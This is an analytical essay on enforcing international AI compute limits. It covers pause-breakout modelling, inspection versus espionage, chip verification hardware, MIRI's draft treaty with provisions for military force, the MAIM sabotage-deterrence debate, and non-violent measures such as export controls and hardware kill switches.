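The growing number of chips creates a separate problem, even if training methods do not improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research only twice as fast.

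The follower advances by doing its own research and picking up the leader's ideas, which at first account for 81 percent of its progress. If it secretly resumes work on the first day while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If both countries comply for two years and the follower then cheats, the gap is the same but the follower has 16 times as much compute, and it catches up in 5.74 months. Like nuclear breakout time, this catch-up time is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

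Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. With a chance p of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so it stops being attractive when

p = (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32 percent.

As the catch-up time shrinks, achieving that 32 percent takes more intensive and therefore more expensive monitoring. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is how much more it gains from a pause than from a race.

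| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most a country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. After that, the agreement is no longer worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up before it ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. It also can't start at the original cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower would then catch up in 4.4 months.

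These figures come from a calibrated example and do not predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. In the model, being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the same example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. A 32 percent chance of discovery might deter a calculating government from cheating without reassuring its rival, because about two in three attempts would go undiscovered.

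The general result depends much less on these choices. As long as compute accumulates during a pause, a cheater needs less and less time to catch up, much as better centrifuges shortened Iran's breakout time. Gan suggests making detection standards stricter as the pause goes on. Limiting the number of chips as well as the size of training runs would also help, since the catch-up time in the model shrinks only because compute grows.

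### Better monitoring, better spying

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it might reveal. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this danger, and Daley argues that AI makes it worse. If an agreement required the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors might check the declarations by asking how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how busy they are. The answers would also help each country work out how fast the other could mobilise its compute, or which of its sites do intelligence work.

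Better analysis catches more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival has stored for years. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying hands over less information, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

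Something similar happened in the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a seismological finding. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

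Daley's loop is plausible, but it is an argument from history that nobody has yet tested on data centres. The record of nuclear inspections is mixed. American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, but the IAEA reported in 1998, in a passage Baker quotes, that it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. This suggests that a careful institution can keep secrets, though a data centre has more secrets to protect than most nuclear plants. Daley would let the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

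### What inspectors could check today

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Ansari also rates physical inspection as ready for use, along with rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records and the analysis of trade data. Software has recognised AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where the operator cooperated. Chips should fairly soon be able to report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers.

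Establishing what the chips computed is much harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their plan needs special monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly checked facility whose results both sides would trust. The task might prove easier than they describe, because they deliberately assumed that methods would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small sites.

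Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include on-chip meters that count operations, and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough of them would be in use some time between 2032 and 2034.

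Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that engineers could probably develop and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Ansari would also accept hardware that reveals tampering without preventing it, as the IAEA's seals do. Such hardware should be easier to build than tamper-proof hardware.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that governments could do without some of this technology if they gave inspectors more access. But inspectors who can enter a site and read its code also see more of what the owner wants to hide. Baker's optimism in 2023 depended on methods for checking chips without exposing secrets, which are still mostly under development three years later.

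Baker also recommended starting with a limited system and expanding it, as the IAEA did when it began with research reactors. The obvious first step would be to count chips at declared sites. Each government could then estimate how much declared compute the other has, and therefore how quickly the other could break a limit, but it could not tell from the count whether the other had already broken it.

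## Proposals to enforce compute limits, premise by premise

Inspectors who count chips can tell governments that something is wrong, but governments still have to decide how to respond, and much of the argument has been about the use of force. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many measures recur.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, raised that possibility in TIME in 2023. His article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called for an end to all large training runs and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better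 than people at nearly all intellectual work, to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. Anyone who expects this will accept a risk of war that others would find absurd.

### A draft treaty with force in reserve

Two years later MIRI researchers wrote a treaty along these lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Their draft sets these limits:

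| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would apply to training at a scale companies had already passed. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they call their figures guesses.

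The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand could do it in a month and would cost about $31 million at the same price, which many governments and companies could afford. The rule on chips therefore gives others more time to respond than the rule on training does. Better methods would undermine both rules, so the draft also restricts research that makes training more efficient.

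A member that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection. Once the coalition's Executive Council calls for one, the suspected country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, compared with up to 24 days for Iran under the 2015 deal. A country may have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

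Those actions, in Article XII, include sabotage, seizure of chips and military attack. A member may take them against any country, inside or outside the agreement, if it has credible evidence of forbidden AI development. Except in an emergency, force must be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

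*The Closing Window* (2026) takes this regime as its model and explains why it concentrates on training. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, containing it may be prohibitively difficult. Force used after a training run ends would therefore probably come too late.

### An inspection needs two votes, an attack only one

The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to call a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Snapback worked similarly, since UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and no permanent member could veto their return.

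Scher and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would rely on an international body, so they let each country run its own checks and give both all the information the coalition collects. Inspectors from both countries would also have continuing access to declared data centres. This should work reasonably well for declared chips. But if American intelligence suspected a hidden site in China, China could refuse the visit that would settle whether the site existed.

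Article XII has no such brake. A member can attack on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could also block a finding against itself. The draft would therefore make bombing a suspected data centre in a rival's territory procedurally easier than inspecting it. This is surely unintended, and adopting the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention would fix most of it.

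The draft also deals with intentions, which inspectors can't establish, by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An attacker would not have to prove intent, which removes a difficulty that the lawyers discussing Iran could not avoid. But the presumption settles the question by definition, so a company that broke the limit to build a better translation system would count as a threat to humanity.

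Scher and colleagues list these precedents for Article XII: the UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the strikes of June 2025, and the pressure on Iraq that ended in the bombing of December 1998. They say that precedents show only that governments will take such measures, not that the measures work. The caution is justified, because Iraq had no UN inspectors for almost four years after the 1998 bombing, and since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where its highly enriched uranium is.

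Under the draft, a member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it could still be attacked afterwards. These terms are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left with its reactor and spent fuel. But a government that leaves because it wants superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips.

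### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to break any AI treaty that is not backed by a threat of force, because armed forces want the abilities the treaty would forbid. But they think such a threat already exists without a treaty, because a government that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI, or about to lose control of it, would try to disable the project. If every government expects this, none will attempt a sudden bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

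MAIM is meant to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and it sets no limit in FLOP. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance how they would escalate, from spying through sabotage to open attack. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and not to fortify them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, and as something that would give governments a reason to accept inspections.

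Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent likely).
2. If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

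Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so Delaney can multiply them to get 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent. The same figures give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
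| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

On these odds, two in five successful Chinese attacks would leave two nuclear powers in an open confrontation. The figures are one analyst's judgement. Raising the probability of each premise by ten percentage points would give MAIM a 39 percent chance of working as described, and lowering each by ten points would give it a 15 percent chance.

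### Would a rival expect to be disempowered?

The argument for the first premise is that if AI systems took over AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a military advantage before anyone caught up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the lead would grow that large. They estimate that China is only about six months behind, point out that it might steal a finished model, and think that both countries could protect their nuclear weapons well enough to keep deterring an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American think tank RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, in which case no country would gain total superiority at a single moment.

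Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability once research accelerates. Their argument has become somewhat more plausible since then, if Amodei is right that AI systems helping to build their successors have drastically sped up progress this year. But faster progress does not necessarily widen the gap, because the follower may accelerate too.

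The premise is about what leaders believe, and they may be wrong. Kennedy thought in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, while a study by his State Department concluded that it would hardly change the balance of power. Exaggerated fear could lead to an unnecessary attack. Leaders could also underestimate the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might not recognise the danger until it was too late to act.

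### Would the rival attack?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat is not credible. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. They fear a "hair-trigger balance" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced training needs enormous data centres that are hard to protect. The two groups seem to have different targets in mind. Stopping one leading project would be much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry, but it would achieve less, since the country could continue elsewhere.

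It is also hard to say when an attack would be warranted. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI development can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that such research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They add that vague threats can also deter, and point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a power cut. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and the step from doing most of it to doing all of it might be visible only in a company's internal records.

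The threat of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, because governments would disable a project before it succeeded. They compare this with American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme.

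That comparison weakens their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed it, and neither did Iraq when it was attacked in 1981 or Syria in 2007. None of the three could retaliate on the scale that China or the United States could. The American decision about China in 1963–64 is a closer precedent. The United States was far stronger and China had not yet tested a bomb, but Lyndon Johnson still decided not to attack alone. China now has nuclear weapons, which would make such an attack even more dangerous.

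The record favours covert sabotage over air strikes. Lindsay found that cyberattacks appeal most to governments that are too afraid of retaliation to do anything stronger, which describes the United States and China well. A Chinese attempt at sabotage is therefore quite plausible. It is less clear that sabotage would delay the United States by six months, as Delaney's second premise requires. Stuxnet may have helped stall the growth of a single plant for about a year and a half, but the plant's output rose throughout. Delaney's 60 percent seems high for an attack that causes a six-month delay, though no past case is similar enough to give a better estimate.

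*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds the condition that each country's AI projects be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for the rival government to watch and disable them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of threatened sabotage and low under an agreed halt. Both work at MIRI, which favours the halt, and their low rating assumes that governments have already agreed to one. The difference in risk is probably real but smaller than their ratings suggest.

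### Would the leader back down?

In the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. In the tabletop exercises he has attended, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI work. This slowed both sides, but he has not yet seen a game in which either had to stop. The RAND authors add that a government loses much the same thing whether it stops its own project or a rival destroys it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

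A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these objections fit together. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and attacks prevent it with probability p. Racing also costs the leader c, which includes protecting the project and suffering any wider attacks. Stopping is worth s. The leader stops if

s > 100 × (1 − p) − c.

If stopping is worth nothing and attacks succeed 80 percent of the time, the leader stops only if the penalty for racing exceeds 20. If attacks mostly cause delay and succeed only 20 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 80. A rival could hardly impose a penalty that large without attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is the escalation that worries Abecassis.

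Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even against a leader that refuses to stop, because the leader would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. In the formula, these effects raise c. But they also give the rival more reason to fear an attack, and Abecassis is right that larger threats are more dangerous.

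Raising s may be safer. If China also stops, the United States no longer has to fear being overtaken, so stopping might be worth 30 to it instead of zero. With p at 80 percent, the United States would then stop even without any extra penalty for racing. Delaney similarly suggests that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself.

This fits the nuclear record. Pressure on Iran produced a freeze in 2013, when it came with an offer Iran could accept. Sabotage and bombing without such an offer mostly failed to bring concessions. Iraq responded to the Osirak raid with a secret programme, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent days after the explosion at Natanz in 2021. Syria apparently gave up, but it never admitted what it had built. All three were weaker than the countries that threatened them, and the United States and China would both find it easier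 to resist than they did.

However, a nuclear power that accepted a compute limit would keep its nuclear weapons, whereas Gaddafi had nothing left to deter an attack with after giving up Libya's nuclear programme. The nuclear power would therefore not have to rely on its rival's good faith to avoid invasion. Its remaining fear would be that the rival was secretly training a model that could make those weapons useless, and better inspection could reduce that fear.

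### Can threats produce the inspections they need?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help governments demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, and the inspections were supposed to let it see. He writes that to escape the circle, a government would have to threaten something other than the AI project, which amounts to blackmail.

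Iraq faced such a threat in 2002. The United States was threatening the whole regime, so it did not need to know where any weapons were, and inspectors got in within months. They had to leave again when the invasion came. In Iran, the threat has had the opposite effect on access since June 2025, perhaps partly because a report on where Iran's uranium is could serve as a list of targets.

A list of data centres could serve the same purpose. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which foreigners can observe without reading a company's code. The world would lose some benefits of advanced AI, but a government could respond to a half-built site over months, without guessing what its rival's models could do.

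### Force against smaller states, and consent

Even if the threat of force is weak between nuclear powers, it remains strong against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China together could plausibly stop a forbidden training run in most other countries. A regime built on Article XII might then work as a bargain in which the two governments enforce it strictly against other countries but hardly at all against each other.

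The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but it offered its non-nuclear members benefits in return, and states could stay out. The draft treaty would not leave states that choice. Its authors think one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so the treaty would deny AI chips to non-members and allow attacks on them. The two Council members could also amend the agreement by themselves, while other members could only suggest changes. In return, members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and a promise of greater safety. Its authors expect most states to join willingly, but they would use sanctions on some that hesitated.

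This raises a legal problem as well as a moral one. A treaty does not bind a state that never joined it. Members can promise each other not to treat an attack as aggression, but they can't waive a non-member's protection under the UN Charter. An attack on a non-member would still need the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence. Self-defence would be hard to claim when most governments do not believe that a large training run could kill everyone.

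It may also be a practical problem. Neither the United States nor China can track the world's chips without help from other countries, including those that make the chips and chipmaking equipment. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for nuclear material, and expresses the hope that other states with important technology will get seats on the Council. These suppliers are well placed to ask for something in return. A country with no chip industry and no nuclear weapons has much less to bargain with, and may cooperate only grudgingly. When the IAEA's Board voted on Syria, many of its developing-country members did not support the finding, though the evidence was strong.

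Force could still be useful, because a wealthy non-member with a few thousand chips could break the limit, and the members would need some way to respond. But there would be no limit unless the United States and China trusted each other, and force against small states could not create that trust.

### Enforcement without force

The least violent way to enforce a compute limit is to stop delivering chips. Few countries can make advanced chips, so a violator that relied on imports could not expand or replace its data centres. Miller's work on nuclear sanctions suggests that threatening a cutoff works best against dependent countries, before they have started the forbidden activity. A cutoff itself works slowly because installed chips keep running, while a forbidden training run might need only weeks.

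The threat is weaker against China, partly because the United States already restricts chip exports to it. China faces those restrictions whether or not it limits its own training, so they give it no reason to comply. To enforce a limit, the United States would have to be willing to relax the controls while China complied. Amodei wants to keep the controls, although he also wants coordination with China eventually.

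Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would keep them for good and give up on treaties. They expect China to sign an AI agreement intending to cheat. Courts and regulators would make American companies comply, they argue, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind, and that verification is nearly impossible because inspectors can't tell from a data centre's inventory what its models are doing.

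Their distrust has some basis, since nobody can yet verify what a large data centre computes. But in their best example, as Dodge and Hochberg write, the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond. Their own remedy, export controls, also depends on enforcement that they consider inadequate. They describe restricted chips reaching forbidden buyers through false paperwork, and Chinese organisations renting access to such chips abroad. In a section that they say an AI model largely wrote, they cite estimates that the Western advantage in chip supply will last five to ten years. Export controls might delay China for that long, but they would not limit American training and would leave China no way to earn relief.

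Governments could threaten to cut off companies' access to their markets, as Macron has suggested. Most European companies left Iran to keep their access to the American market, and an AI company with customers around the world might respond the same way. A military laboratory has no customers to lose, so the threat would affect commercial developers but not the most secret projects.

Penalties could also take effect without a new decision, as they did under snapback. A compute agreement could make chip deliveries or training permits lapse unless both powers renewed them. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for medium-sized training runs, which can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors both approve. But under their proposal, inspections and penalties also require both powers to agree. Automatic penalties have limits too, since Russia and China have refused to recognise the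 sanctions that snapback restored.

Shared control over hardware would be harder to ignore. Scher and colleagues mention several possibilities that they left out of their draft:

- Each power could install switches that let it permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Countries could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner broke the agreement.

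Hendrycks and colleagues also favour joint off-switches. A switch could act within minutes, well inside any response window, and would kill nobody directly. Governments could also restore a licence once the violator complied, whereas bombing leaves little to restore. The third option resembles Iran's shipment of enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 deal, which put the material out of Iran's reach.

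But the same chips may run hospitals, banks and government offices. A country that could switch them off could use that power in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, and a hacker who gained access to the switch could use it for any purpose. Each government would have to trust the other not to abuse its control, so building the control into hardware would not remove the assurance problem. The technology is also not ready. Ansari estimates that even chips that can reliably report what they are doing would not be common before the early 2030s, and older chips would remain outside the system. A weaker version, in which governments license only new chips and only for a few months at a time, looks more achievable, and if someone abused it, it would lose its force gradually instead of all at once.

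Mazarr's alternative is to give up threats of preventive attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also deter attacks by making its society and data centres harder to damage and by keeping the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND, likewise want the United States to prepare for advanced AI however it arrives, without restricting the pace of progress. The promise not to attack would suit a compute limit well, because it is the assurance that MAIM lacks. But Mazarr would also protect the AI industry by hiding and dispersing parts of it, which would conflict with a compute limit because chips need to stay where inspectors can count them.

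### When everyone trusts the inspectors

Even if the sceptics are wrong and inspectors can do their job, Miles Brundage argues, agreement on the facts does not settle what to do about a government that does not want to follow the rules. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Israel was bombing Iran in June 2025. He points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and the country was bombed anyway. He supports an international inspectorate for AI and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear technology.

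Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects something similar with AI. An inspectorate could monitor the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but it would struggle with the thousand largest, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

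Such disagreements would be more dangerous if governments had less time to resolve them. The 2015 deal gave governments about a year to argue over Iran's intentions, and Brundage thinks the war might not have happened if the deal had survived. He writes that the decisive change in AI might take months or hours, and that nobody knows which. He suggests that AI auditors could eventually check details that human inspectors would miss or reach too late. Governments on both sides would still have to be persuaded to trust the auditors' findings.
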